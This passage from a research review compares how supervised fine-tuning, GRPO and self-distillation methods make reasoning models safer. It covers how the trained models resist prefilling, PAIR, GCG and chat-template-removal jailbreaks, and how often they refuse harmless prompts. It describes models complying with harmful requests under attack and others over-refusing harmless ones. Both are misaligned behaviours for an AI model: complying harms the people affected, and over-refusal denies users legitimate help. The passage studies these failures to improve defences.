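GRPO lowered attack success in 17 of the 36 individual comparisons, raised it in 18 and left it unchanged in one. Some changes were much larger than the average. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher, WildJailbreak attack success fell from 26.5% to 10.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, but rose from 11.0% to 34.1% for the Llama student.

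The lack of an average gain is striking because Pathmanathan and Huang used the same model to give both the reward and the final grades, which should inflate GRPO's scores.

The settings may explain the swings. GRPO ran at a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for SFT and 14 times the rate in TARS, with no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. The training prompts may also have been too easy. If the students already refused most of them after SFT, most groups of responses would have been entirely safe, and the students would have learned little from GRPO that helped against disguised requests. A sweep of learning rates would show whether these students can gain reliably from GRPO.

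### The reward and over-refusal

FATE's ablation also shows the drawbacks of rewarding safety alone. Compared with SFT only, the safety-only version slightly lowered the success rate of injection attacks, but it also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 36.1% to 28.6%. It also properly refused fewer harmful requests. The reward may not be the only cause, because Yin and colleagues' appendix suggests that this version also chose its SFT repairs by their security scores alone.

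InvThink's default reward has the same weakness, because a refusal earns the maximum reward on any prompt. After SFT and GRPO, the Qwen3-8B model refused 36.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward whenever the model refused a prompt that a judge considered safe, but this rate fell only to 32.0%.

A model with SFT alone refused 98.0% of the same prompts, so GRPO may have restored some helpfulness. However, the SFT-only model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained only on refusals. The difference in base model and data more likely explains the lower refusal rate after GRPO, because nothing in the default reward encourages a model to answer harmless questions.

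The same SFT-only model scored 1.23 on TRIDENT, safer than the 1.53 for Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and GRPO in the main comparison. TRIDENT contains only harmful requests, so a model that refuses almost everything scores very well. InvThink's TRIDENT scores therefore can't show how much of GRPO's gain came from better judgement and how much from refusing more often. Measuring over-refusal on the same model before and after GRPO would separate the two.

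## Supervised training on the model's own responses

Unlike SFT on a teacher's traces, GRPO trains a model on its own responses and scores them with a reward. If GRPO's benefits come mainly from using the model's own responses, SFT on such responses should provide most of the same benefits with much less compute.

Most of the evidence suggests that models tend to keep their reasoning ability when they train on their own text, with or without a reward. The evidence on safety is conflicting. One team found that SFT on a small model's own refusals made it safer than GRPO did, while another found that GRPO made three larger models safer than SFT on their own refusals did. In a third approach, the model writes fresh responses and a prompted copy of it corrects them token by token. This often did better than either SFT or GRPO.

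### How ThinkSafe works

The simplest way to train on a model's own text is to sample responses, discard the unsafe ones and fine-tune on the rest. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a strict version of this in *THINKSAFE*, sampling five responses to each prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing this filter, while one that it handles safely half the time has a 3% chance. The training data therefore consist mostly of prompts that need no correction. After this training, Qwen3-8B had an average safety error of 21.3 on the four tests that Chen and colleagues also used, slightly worse than 19.6 before training.

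ThinkSafe gets safe responses by asking for them:

1. Lee and colleagues take the harmful and harmless prompts in SafeChain and make a frozen copy of the model.
2. The copy writes one response to each harmful prompt, after an instruction that calls the prompt harmful and tells the model to refuse. It answers the harmless prompts without any instruction.
3. Llama-Guard-3 checks the responses, and Lee and colleagues discard those it labels unsafe.
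4. They delete the instruction and run ordinary SFT on the remaining traces and answers for three passes.

This method is context distillation, as in deliberative alignment, but with a two-sentence instruction in place of a written policy. The instruction alone made most responses to harmful prompts safe. Llama-Guard rejected fewer than 0.5% of those from the 8-billion-parameter models, 4.8% from Qwen3-0.6B and 12.9% from the smallest R1-Distill model. Using a different guard model barely changed the results, but the wording of the instruction mattered more. Instructing Qwen3-0.6B to assess the risks or the user's intent before refusing produced a less safe model than simply instructing it to refuse.

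Including reasoning in the refusals usually helped too. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning traces from the refusals but kept them for harmless prompts, the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's safety error rose from 19.1 to 33.7, although Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 29.6 to 27.0. The change also lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on four reasoning tests from 77.2% to 57.8%, perhaps because switching between reasoning and not reasoning disrupted the model's usual behavior.

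### Why a model's own responses should change it less

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to prefer self-written data. Suppose a filter accepts a share s of the frozen model's responses to a prompt. Let π₀ be the frozen model, and let π₀⁺ be the same model restricted to accepted responses, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Then for any distribution r over accepted responses,

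KL(r, π₀) = −log s + KL(r, π₀⁺)

The first term is the least the model must change to give only accepted responses. If the filter accepts 20% of the model's responses, this term is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. The second term is zero only when r equals π₀⁺, which means that the accepted responses keep their original relative odds. A teacher model gives safe responses different relative odds, so copying it changes the student more than safety requires.

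ThinkSafe reaches this minimum on harmless prompts but not necessarily on harmful ones, because the instruction to refuse also changes how likely each response is. It might, for example, favour curt refusals over gentle redirections. ThinkSafe's data are closer to the original model than a teacher's if and only if the teacher's extra divergence, averaged over all prompts, exceeds the average extra divergence that the instruction causes on harmful prompts, multiplied by those prompts' share of the data.

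Lee and colleagues test this only indirectly, by measuring how predictable each dataset is to the model before fine-tuning. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's safety data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1 (lower is more predictable). Repetitive text also has lower perplexity, so formulaic refusals may explain some of this gap. A small divergence also doesn't guarantee good scores on reasoning tests.

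Maximizing a reward minus β times a KL penalty ideally produces a model that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(reward/β). Suppose safe responses get a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0. With β at 0.04, as in Lee and colleagues' GRPO runs, this multiplies the probability of each safe response relative to each unsafe one by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. The safe responses' probabilities relative to one another don't change, so the result is almost exactly π₀⁺. GRPO rescales its rewards and never reaches this ideal, but the calculation suggests that training with a simple safety reward and training on safety-filtered responses have much the same target.

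### The comparison with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO and with on-policy self-distillation. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced the latter technique and applied it to problems with known solutions. The same model acts as student and teacher, but only the teacher sees the solution. On-policy distillation in general is now common in training reasoning models. The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it, according to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

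For safety, the instruction to refuse takes the place of the solution. The student writes a rollout without the instruction. The teacher, a frozen copy that sees the instruction on harmful prompts, writes nothing. It only computes how likely each possible next token is at every point in the student's rollout. With c standing for the instruction, training minimizes

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), π₀(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

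Suppose the student assigns 80% probability to starting its answer with "Sure" and 20% to starting with "I", while the teacher assigns 10% and 90%. The loss at that position is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. The loss is zero when both models assign the same probabilities.

This method is closer to RL than to ordinary SFT, despite its name. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives each sampled token its own advantage, equal to the teacher's log probability for that token minus the student's. The method needs no judge to score whole responses.

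| Method | Author of the training responses | When the model writes them | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's data | Another model | Before training | The example's next token |
| ThinkSafe | The model, told to refuse harmful prompts | Before training | The example's next token |
| On-policy self-distillation | The model, without the instruction | Throughout training | The teacher's probabilities at every token |
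| GRPO | The model, without the instruction | Throughout training | One reward per response |

The test used Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study. The reasoning score is the average across AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA. The ThinkSafe times include the time spent generating the data.

| Training | Average safety error (lower is better) | Average reasoning score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
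| None | 48.22 | 44.95 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.65 | 43.97 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe + KL | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe was more than seven points safer than GRPO and took about one-seventh of the time, but its reasoning score was 1.7 points lower. The KL variant nearly closed the reasoning gap. On harmless prompts, it trains the model to match the frozen copy's full probability distribution over the next token, instead of only raising the probability of the token in the example. The resulting model was also the safest of all, so good results on safety and reasoning didn't require fresh rollouts.

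GRPO and on-policy self-distillation both learned from fresh rollouts and had the same reasoning score, but self-distillation was eight points safer. Training on the model's own text can't explain that difference, since both methods did it. In self-distillation, the teacher gave feedback at every token, and its instruction explicitly identified which prompts were harmful. GRPO had to find safe responses by sampling, guided only by a Llama-Guard score and a format check.

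Poor settings are more likely than vanishing advantages to have been GRPO's main problem here. GRPO used the same learning rate and batch size as ThinkSafe, not values chosen for RL. If the batch size of eight counted rollouts rather than prompts, each update depended on a single prompt. Vanishing advantages were probably a smaller problem because the untrained model responded safely to more than a third of the harmful test prompts, so many groups of eight rollouts should have contained both safe and unsafe responses.

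The GRPO comparison also covers only this small model, and Chen and colleagues' later tests of plain GRPO on larger models gave mixed results. All the methods updated a small set of added parameters (LoRA). This may have made ThinkSafe less effective, since ThinkSafe training led to far fewer harmful responses when another team updated all the model's parameters.

### Swapping teachers between model families

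In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the responses' source. They had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model each write a ThinkSafe dataset, then trained each model on the other's. They used the same instruction and filter for both datasets, and the models are similar in size.

Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by half a point when it trained on its own responses and by 22.6 points when it trained on the R1-Distill model's responses. The R1-Distill model also reasoned worse after training on Qwen3-1.7B's responses, but its safety error fell by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points when it trained on its own. Swapping responses between two larger models, Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, again hurt both models' reasoning and made the R1-Distill model safer.

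Training on self-written responses preserved reasoning ability, but those responses weren't always the best data for safety. The R1-Distill models had little safety training to draw on, and another model's refusals could teach them something they didn't already do well. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model with no safety training may not produce useful refusals even when told to.

### OPSA and the choice of instruction

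ThinkSafe trains a model on a fixed set of its own responses, which become less like its current output as training proceeds. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fresh responses work better. Its method, OPSA, uses SafeChain's prompts but has the model write new responses throughout training, while a frozen, prompted copy of the model corrects every token.

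OPSA instructs the teacher how to handle both harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, refusal is the "only allowed action", and the instruction rules out safer versions, academic discussion and partial answers. On harmless prompts, the teacher must answer directly, without refusing or adding warnings. The loss averages the two directions of KL divergence between student and teacher.

Fu and colleagues chose the refusal instruction by its teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which adding the instruction changes the frozen model's response from unsafe to safe. GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions, and the team trained models with three of them. On Qwen3-0.6B, the instructions with higher flip rates produced safer models. Those with flip rates of 11%, 71% and 78% led to harmful responses on 73%, 11% and 5% of HarmBench prompts, respectively.

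Fu and colleagues' detailed figures contradict their claim that over-refusal didn't rise with the flip rate. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% after training with the weakest instruction and 23.5% with the strongest. The other two models tested also refused far more with the strongest instruction. Fu and colleagues measured flip rates on HarmBench, which was also one of the final tests, so OPSA's HarmBench scores may somewhat overstate how well it works.

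The main experiment compared OPSA with ThinkSafe on five models. Fu and colleagues used the same prompts for both methods and trained all the parameters. The harmful-response rates below are averages over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the refusal rates are averages over XSTest and WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The last column gives the average score on GSM8K, MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

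| Model | Harmful responses, ThinkSafe → OPSA | Harmless prompts refused, ThinkSafe → OPSA | Reasoning and coding, ThinkSafe → OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% → 15.4% | 14.8% → 6.4% | 44.3% → 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% → 3.9% | 4.6% → 11.9% | 67.8% → 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% → 1.9% | 8.1% → 6.2% | 83.3% → 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% → 32.3% | 13.9% → 6.3% | 57.6% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% → 8.8% | 8.0% → 4.1% | 71.1% → 71.8% |

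OPSA improved all three measures on three of the models. On Qwen3-1.7B, it reduced harmful responses by ten points but increased refusals of harmless prompts by seven points. On Qwen3-8B, it was slightly less safe. OPSA lowered reasoning and coding scores by an average of 0.4 points across the five models, while ThinkSafe lowered them by 3.5 points. More than half of OPSA's advantage on these scores came from HumanEval, a small test.

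ThinkSafe's models refused harmless prompts more often in WildJailbreak (8% to 27%) than in XSTest (at most 5%). OPSA refused fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts on every model except Qwen3-1.7B. This may be because OPSA has a separate instruction for harmless prompts, which ThinkSafe lacks.

OPSA's lead didn't depend on a large dataset. With a tenth of SafeChain's prompts, OPSA's composite safety score was still 8.3 points above ThinkSafe's on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 points above on R1-Distill-1.5B. Fu and colleagues also varied the number of harmful prompts and the ratio of harmless to harmful ones, and OPSA did better in 46 of 48 combinations.

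### Results under attack

Fu and colleagues then ran four kinds of attack on 159 HarmBench behaviours. The averages below come from their results for the five models.

| Attack | Success against ThinkSafe | Success against OPSA | Models on which OPSA did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 6.4% | 1.3% | 5 of 5 |
| PAP | 6.0% | 5.3% | 3 of 5, with one tie |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 14.5% | 15.1% | 3 of 5 |
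| PAIR | 21.8% | 22.0% | 2 of 5 |

Prefilling forces the model to begin its trace with a sentence about giving clear instructions to help the user. Training with OPSA protected every model against this attack far better than ThinkSafe did, except Qwen3-8B, where ThinkSafe already had almost no failures. The two methods did about equally well on average against the other attacks. Fu and colleagues call all four attacks adaptive, but only PAIR revises its prompts based on each model's replies, and OPSA had no advantage against PAIR.

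A low average attack success rate can also hide how many behaviours remain vulnerable. For each behaviour, Fu and colleagues tried 113 human-written templates and sampled three responses to each. Against the ThinkSafe version of Qwen3-8B, 1.4% of attempts succeeded, but at least one of the 339 attempts succeeded for 90.6% of the behaviours. For OPSA, these figures were 0.7% and 61.6%.

### Corrections in the first tokens

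Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's resistance to prefilling to its corrections being concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. They compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy given a safety prompt, using 500 responses to harmful prompts. The two differed most in the first ten tokens and much less after about the thirtieth. The largest differences were at openings such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks that begin a structured answer. SFT weights every token equally, so it puts no extra emphasis on these early tokens. The model differed from the safety-prompted copy much more after ThinkSafe training than after OPSA.

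That last result is partly circular, because OPSA trains the model to match this same copy. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with on-policy self-distillation and limited how many tokens it wrote per response during training. When the model wrote only the first 32 tokens, the share of safe responses across four tests rose from 54.4% to 80.3%. The share reached 85.1% with 512 tokens, then fell to 82.8% with 1,024.

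Longer rollouts can hurt training because the teacher must continue from what the student has already written. Liu and colleagues found that the further an unsafe response had gone, the less often the teacher could turn it into a safe one. Their method, EOPSA, starts with rollouts of 128 tokens and lengthens them once the teacher can turn at least 75% of the longer ones into safe responses.

EOPSA also trains on only about 2% of tokens, those where the teacher turns towards refusing or considering risk. One experiment trained only on tokens where the student's next word was about carrying out the request, such as "make", and the teacher's was about assessing it, such as "check". Responses averaged less than one such token each, yet 89.3% of the model's responses were safe after this training, compared with 83.5% after training on every token.

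But the choice of tokens may matter less than this suggests. Training only on punctuation and grammatical words such as "the" and "of" still raised the share of safe responses to 75.6%. The refusal instruction probably affects the teacher's predictions throughout the response, so even apparently neutral tokens carry some information about refusing.

### Separating source, freshness and reward

Most comparisons of SFT and GRPO change three parts of training at once. Together, the ThinkSafe and OPSA studies vary them separately. Swapping teachers changes the source of the data. Switching from ThinkSafe to on-policy self-distillation means the data is sampled from the current model during training, and switching from self-distillation to GRPO replaces the teacher with a reward.

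The test of freshness is the least controlled because OPSA also differs in other ways. It uses the teacher's full probabilities instead of single example tokens, and it adds an instruction for harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues also don't make clear whether their ThinkSafe data came from the same strict refusal instruction or the milder original. A better-controlled test would keep ordinary SFT and have the updated model rewrite its dataset after each pass, which Lee and colleagues suggest as future work.

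Liu and colleagues compared all of these methods on three models, extending the comparison with GRPO beyond Qwen3-0.6B. Each table cell gives the average share of safe responses on four harm tests, then the average share of harmless prompts refused on XSTest and the similar benchmark OKTest.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% / 0.2% | 71.4% / 1.2% | 45.2% / 1.4% |
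| SFT on STAR-1 | 88.3% / 22.8% | 92.8% / 13.2% | 92.0% / 29.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5% / 2.6% | 93.0% / 2.8% | 70.4% / 4.2% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 83.5% / 6.8% | 94.2% / 4.0% | 75.6% / 5.4% |
| OPSA | 88.7% / 10.6% | 96.7% / 6.4% | 93.4% / 12.6% |
| GRPO | 83.7% / 13.4% | 95.1% / 7.4% | 85.4% / 8.2% |

Here GRPO gave more safe responses than ThinkSafe on all three models, reversing ThinkSafe's earlier lead. GRPO also scored better on the four-test average that Lee and colleagues used, even though that average penalizes over-refusal and ThinkSafe refused far fewer harmless prompts. OPSA was safer than GRPO on every model, so strong safety results don't require a reward. But OPSA's three-point advantage over ThinkSafe in reasoning did not appear again, with differences of −0.3, −0.5 and +0.9 points. The comparison between OPSA and basic self-distillation isn't controlled, because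 OPSA used about 20 times as much data.

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of how training affects general ability, although its three models don't write long reasoning traces. The paper compares SFT on another model's safe responses, reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward based on a written policy, and self-distillation on the model's own responses with that written policy in the teacher's prompt. On every model, the three methods produced average harm rates within about one point of each other. SFT lowered the average score on three general tests by 3.5 to 5.8 points, whereas GRPO and self-distillation changed it by less than one point. GRPO and self-distillation use very different training signals, so their shared advantage probably comes from training on the model's own text.

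One weakness of self-distillation is that the student copies the teacher's caution. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images as well as text, with a list of safety principles in the teacher's prompt. On the BeaverTails-V benchmark, self-distillation and GRPO did about equally well on safety, winning 64.5% and 63.8% of comparisons with the original model. But self-distillation won only 25.0% of the helpfulness comparisons, while GRPO won 50.7%. The safety principles had made the teacher's answers short and formulaic, and the student copied this style.

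GRPO wasn't consistently more helpful. On another benchmark, VLGuard, its rate of answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 51.8%. Wen and colleagues' solution was to fine-tune the teacher on a mixture of safe and expressive responses before distilling from it, which improved both safety and helpfulness.

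## Attacks and prompt formats not seen in training

Developers can't train a model on every attack it will face, so safety training has to carry over to unfamiliar prompts. The evidence is mixed on whether RL achieves this better than SFT, as many researchers expect. In two direct comparisons, RL models resisted PAIR's rewording far better than SFT models, but in one of them the SFT model did better against GCG. Both kinds of training can also leave a model less safe when someone removes the chat template, the fixed markers that normally surround a user's request. The SFT and RL models were often trained on different prompts, so the training signal may not explain the differences between them.

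### Four degrees of novelty

Held-out attacks can differ from the safety training data a little or a lot.

| What is new at test time | Example | What could produce a good score without better judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts, but not their style | Unseen WildJailbreak prompts, after training on others | Recognising the style |
| The style of attack | WildJailbreak prompts, after training on plain requests | Refusing anything oddly worded |
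| An attack optimized against the trained model | GCG, PAIR or TAP | A weak attacker, or too few attempts |
| The chat template | Familiar prompts without the usual markers | Refusing nearly everything |

WildJailbreak appears in the first two rows because researchers use it both ways. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced it as training data. The team extracted about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and grouped them into 5,688 clusters. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests using several tactics at once. The dataset has 262,000 prompt-response pairs, including harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

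Nguyen and colleagues took all their safety prompts from BeaverTails, so WildJailbreak's prompt style was new to their models. Hu and colleagues used WildJailbreak prompts in their DPO stage and tested on SorryBench instead. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran RL on 300 prompts from WildTeaming, the method used to build WildJailbreak, and then tested on new WildJailbreak prompts in the same style. A 20% harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak is therefore more impressive in Nguyen and colleagues' study than in *RAPO*.

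Optimized attacks also vary in how closely they resemble training data. Against Vicuna-7B, successful GCG prompts had a perplexity of about 4,063, compared with 9.4 for PAIR and 8.7 for WildTeaming. Training on WildJailbreak may help against PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary fluent text, but GCG's strings are unlike anything in a normal safety dataset.

### RAPO and the length of safety reasoning

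RAPO (risk-aware preference optimization) uses GRPO, despite its name. Wei and colleagues designed it on the theory that a model needs more safety reasoning to resist a more complex attack.

They model a disguised request as the average of one harmful concept and k harmless ones, such as a role-play setting or a coding task. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the model's refusal signal for the plain request. Averaging dilutes the signal to δ/(k + 1). Each reasoning step that identifies the harm adds η(1 − δ)/(k + 1), where η sets how much the model learns from a step. If refusing requires the full δ, the number of steps t must satisfy

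t ≥ δk / (η(1 − δ))

With δ and η both at 0.5, the model needs two steps for every harmless concept. This linear model is highly simplified, so it motivates the method but doesn't show that real models work this way.

Wei and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-1.7B fit the theory. They used StrataSword, a set of jailbreaks in three levels of complexity. Attack success rose from 9% at the simplest level to 58% at the most complex. Over the same range, the share of the trace spent on safety reasoning fell from 55% to 25% when the model refused, and from 27% to 6% when it complied. But they counted any sentence with a word such as "illegal", "cannot" or "refrain" as safety reasoning. A trace in which the model decides to refuse will usually contain such words, so part of the correlation between safety reasoning and refusal comes from how they measured safety reasoning.

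RAPO starts with SFT on 400 StrataSword prompts and 400 harmless ones. The model itself writes the examples and is instructed to open each trace with a paragraph of safety reasoning. This paragraph has two or three sentences for a direct request and at least eight for a complex one.

GRPO then trains the model on the sum of two rewards. One is +1 if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. The other is 1 if the opening paragraph's length and depth suit the prompt, 0 if it is too short or too long, and −1 if it strays from safety. For example, if a complex attack calls for an opening paragraph of more than eight sentences, a model that writes ten and refuses gets 2, one that writes six and refuses gets 1, and one that writes six and complies gets −1.

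The paragraph reward depends more on the prompt's complexity than on its danger. The judge's instructions assign a one-sentence question to the lowest level, "whether safe or harmful", and long prompts to the highest. A long, harmless coding task can therefore require more safety reasoning than a short request for a weapon.

Wei and colleagues' ablation on Qwen3-1.7B separates the stages and rewards. JailbreakBench contains direct harmful requests, and lower is better in both columns.

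| Training | JailbreakBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 70.9% |
| SFT only | 1% | 36.1% |
| Plain GRPO | 13% | 31.4% |
| RAPO, paragraph reward only | 1% | 34.4% |
| RAPO, answer reward only | 0% | 22.3% |
| Full RAPO | 0% | 15.8% |

SFT was enough for direct requests, but the RL stage more than halved the success rate of complex attacks. But the RL stage also introduced the WildTeaming prompts. When Wei and colleagues trained RAPO on harmless prompts alone, WildJailbreak attack success was 37.2%, about the same as after SFT. The gain therefore depended on harmful prompts in the training mix, and SFT on the same 300 prompts might have produced some of it, but they didn't test this.

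The ordinary reward for good answers also helped more than the paragraph reward, although the two worked best together. Plain GRPO, which also used the answer reward but apparently skipped the SFT stage, did nine points worse than RAPO trained with only that reward. This is further evidence that an SFT warm start helps GRPO.

SFT can also beat GRPO on these attacks. Training on STAR-1's original data gave WildJailbreak attack success rates of 21.8% on Qwen3-1.7B and 21.3% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 31.4% and 38.5% for plain GRPO trained on WildTeaming prompts. On the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, GRPO had the lower rate, 42.5% compared with 49.4%. The STAR-1 models' resistance came with more over-refusal. On Qwen3-1.7B, the STAR-1 model answered 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the GRPO model answered 95%.

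Results on fixed prompts were a poor predictor of results against an adaptive attacker. Wei and colleagues tested two other recipes on Qwen3-1.7B: Intent-Aware, which uses SFT to teach a model to infer the user's intent, and IPO, which trains on preferences between corrected and uncorrected reasoning. On the fixed prompts of WildJailbreak, their attack success rates were almost equal, at 22.3% and 20.7%. Under PAIR, an adaptive attack, the rates were 14% for Intent-Aware and 40% for IPO.

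RAPO's rate under PAIR was 17% on Qwen3-1.7B, slightly worse than Intent-Aware's. On the R1-Distill model it was 15%, far better than Intent-Aware's 39% and STAR-1's 55%. The attacker in these tests was an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, and a stronger model would probably have found more prompts that worked. Wei and colleagues didn't run PAIR or TAP against the SFT-only or plain GRPO models, so how much the RL stage helped against adaptive attacks is unknown.

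### Removing the chat template

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the chat template. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), who also developed EOPSA, asked in *DeShortcut-Align* whether safety training depends on the template. In one example, a model trained on STAR-1 refused to write fake reviews for a phone repair shop and its rival when the template was present. Without it, the model planned how to make the reviews convincing and then helped.

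They measured the share of safe responses with and without the template on three sets of harmful prompts: WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT requests rewritten with PAIR and PAP, and real requests from the WildChat logs. The template loss is the difference between the two shares, averaged over the three sets. They also tested PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older RL method that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing rollouts in a group. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model.

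| Training | Safe responses, with → without template | Template loss | Harmless prompts refused | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% → 45.2% | 1.22 | 1.7% | 92.8% | 39.8% | 89.6% |
| SFT | 90.2% → 77.4% | 12.83 | 48.7% | 90.2% | 31.3% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 98.2% → 80.8% | 17.41 | 79.3% | 90.8% | 34.3% | 83.5% |
| GRPO | 99.9% → 93.4% | 6.54 | 74.3% | 91.8% | 34.9% | 84.8% |

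When the template was removed, PPO's model lost the most safety of the three trained models and GRPO's lost the least. PPO's model was still slightly safer than SFT's, because it had started from a higher level. Both RL models also refused about three-quarters of harmless prompts. A model that refuses almost everything should lose little safety when its prompt format changes, which may partly explain GRPO's small loss. It can't be the whole explanation, since PPO's model refused even more.

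The SFT settings were more reasonable than in the TARS study. The learning rate was one-thirtieth as high, and the model kept nearly all its mathematical ability. But SFT used STAR-1's 1,000 harmful prompts for training, whereas GRPO used about 400 from other datasets, including a collection of real jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues had also removed prompts on which the model always failed or always succeeded, since these give GRPO nothing to learn from.

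GRPO's advantage also disappeared on a larger model. The 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model had a template loss of 7.55 points after SFT and 11.65 after GRPO. Without the template, both versions responded safely to about 88% of harmful prompts. They refused similar shares of harmless prompts, 45% after SFT and 42% after GRPO. GRPO preserved coding ability much better. Its scores stayed within a point of the original model's, while SFT lost ten points on LiveCodeBench and twelve on HumanEval.

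Qwen3-4B lost 15.81 points after SFT and 13.46 after GRPO. It lost 13.75 points without either, so much of its dependence on the template probably came from Alibaba's own training.

Liu and colleagues repeated only the SFT experiments with different random seeds, using Qwen3-1.7B. Standard SFT gave template losses of 25.0, 25.3 and 21.1 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4. If other training runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 3.3 points. The gaps between SFT and GRPO on the three larger models are 6.3, 4.1 and 2.4 points, all less than twice that, and the 4.1-point gap favours SFT. Only the 10.9-point gap between PPO and GRPO is clearly larger than chance would explain, so the two RL methods differ more from each other than either does from SFT.

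The DeShortcut-Align method adds harmless prompts that contain words associated with refusals, such as "exploit", to the training and also trains the model to give the same safe response when its attention to the template is blocked. On the 7-billion-parameter model, these changes reduced the template loss to 3.57 points with SFT and 3.63 with GRPO, and over-refusal to 34% and 31%, respectively. Most of the reduction in template loss came from blocking attention. Without it, the loss was about 13 or 14 points.

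So the dependence on the template has a direct remedy that works about equally well with SFT and GRPO at this size. With the remedy in place, the GRPO model was still 11 points safer than the SFT model, with or without the template. The difference in training prompts could account for some of that gap.

### GCG, PAIR and TAP

Liu and colleagues also attacked the 7-billion-parameter models with GCG, PAIR and TAP, using 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. They adapted GCG and PAIR to reasoning models as Kim and colleagues did.

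Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a paper with several of the same authors, used the same test for another RL recipe. SAVeR² fine-tunes a model on 100 examples and then runs GRPO with four safety rewards. They check whether the trace assesses the request, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The recipe also trains on mathematics and coding. If g is the gradient for safety, h is the gradient for reasoning and the two conflict (g · h < 0), it replaces g with

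g − (g · h / |h|²) × h

which removes the part of the safety update that would directly work against reasoning.

The table gives the share of requests on which each attack failed, so higher is better. RealSafe-R1 uses only supervised fine-tuning, on 15,000 safe reasoning traces.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92% | 70% | 86% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| SFT, RealSafe-R1 | 89% | 94% | 98% |
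| SFT with DeShortcut-Align | 95% | 86% | 94% |
| RL | 84% | 96% | 98% |
| RL with DeShortcut-Align | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| SAVeR² | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Standard SFT beat standard RL by eight points under GCG but lost by 26 under PAIR. Kim and colleagues found the same reversal between SFT with reasoning and RL without it. Which method does better overall therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind the researchers include.

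The choice of supervised data mattered as much as the switch to RL. RealSafe-R1 resisted PAIR 24 points better than standard SFT and was within two points of RL. It also tied with RL under TAP and did better under GCG. SAVeR² led RealSafe-R1 by seven requests out of 100 under GCG and four under PAIR, and tied with it under TAP.

RealSafe-R1 resisted attacks but also refused most harmless prompts (69% in Liu and colleagues' tests). It is unclear whether the RL model avoided this problem, because the two papers label that model differently. Sun and colleagues report identical attack results for TARS to those Liu and colleagues report for "RL". The model refused 12% of harmless prompts if it is TARS, but 74% if it is the standard GRPO model.

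Sun and colleagues provide another comparison of GRPO with supervised-only training, across three sizes of R1-Distill model. The figures are shares of safe responses.

| Model size | StrongREJECT with PAIR: STAR-1 / GRPO | WildJailbreak: STAR-1 / GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 97.8% / 95.4% | 85.6% / 93.2% |
| 7 billion | 98.4% / 94.6% | 89.6% / 99.2% |
| 14 billion | 99.7% / 97.2% | 92.8% / 95.2% |

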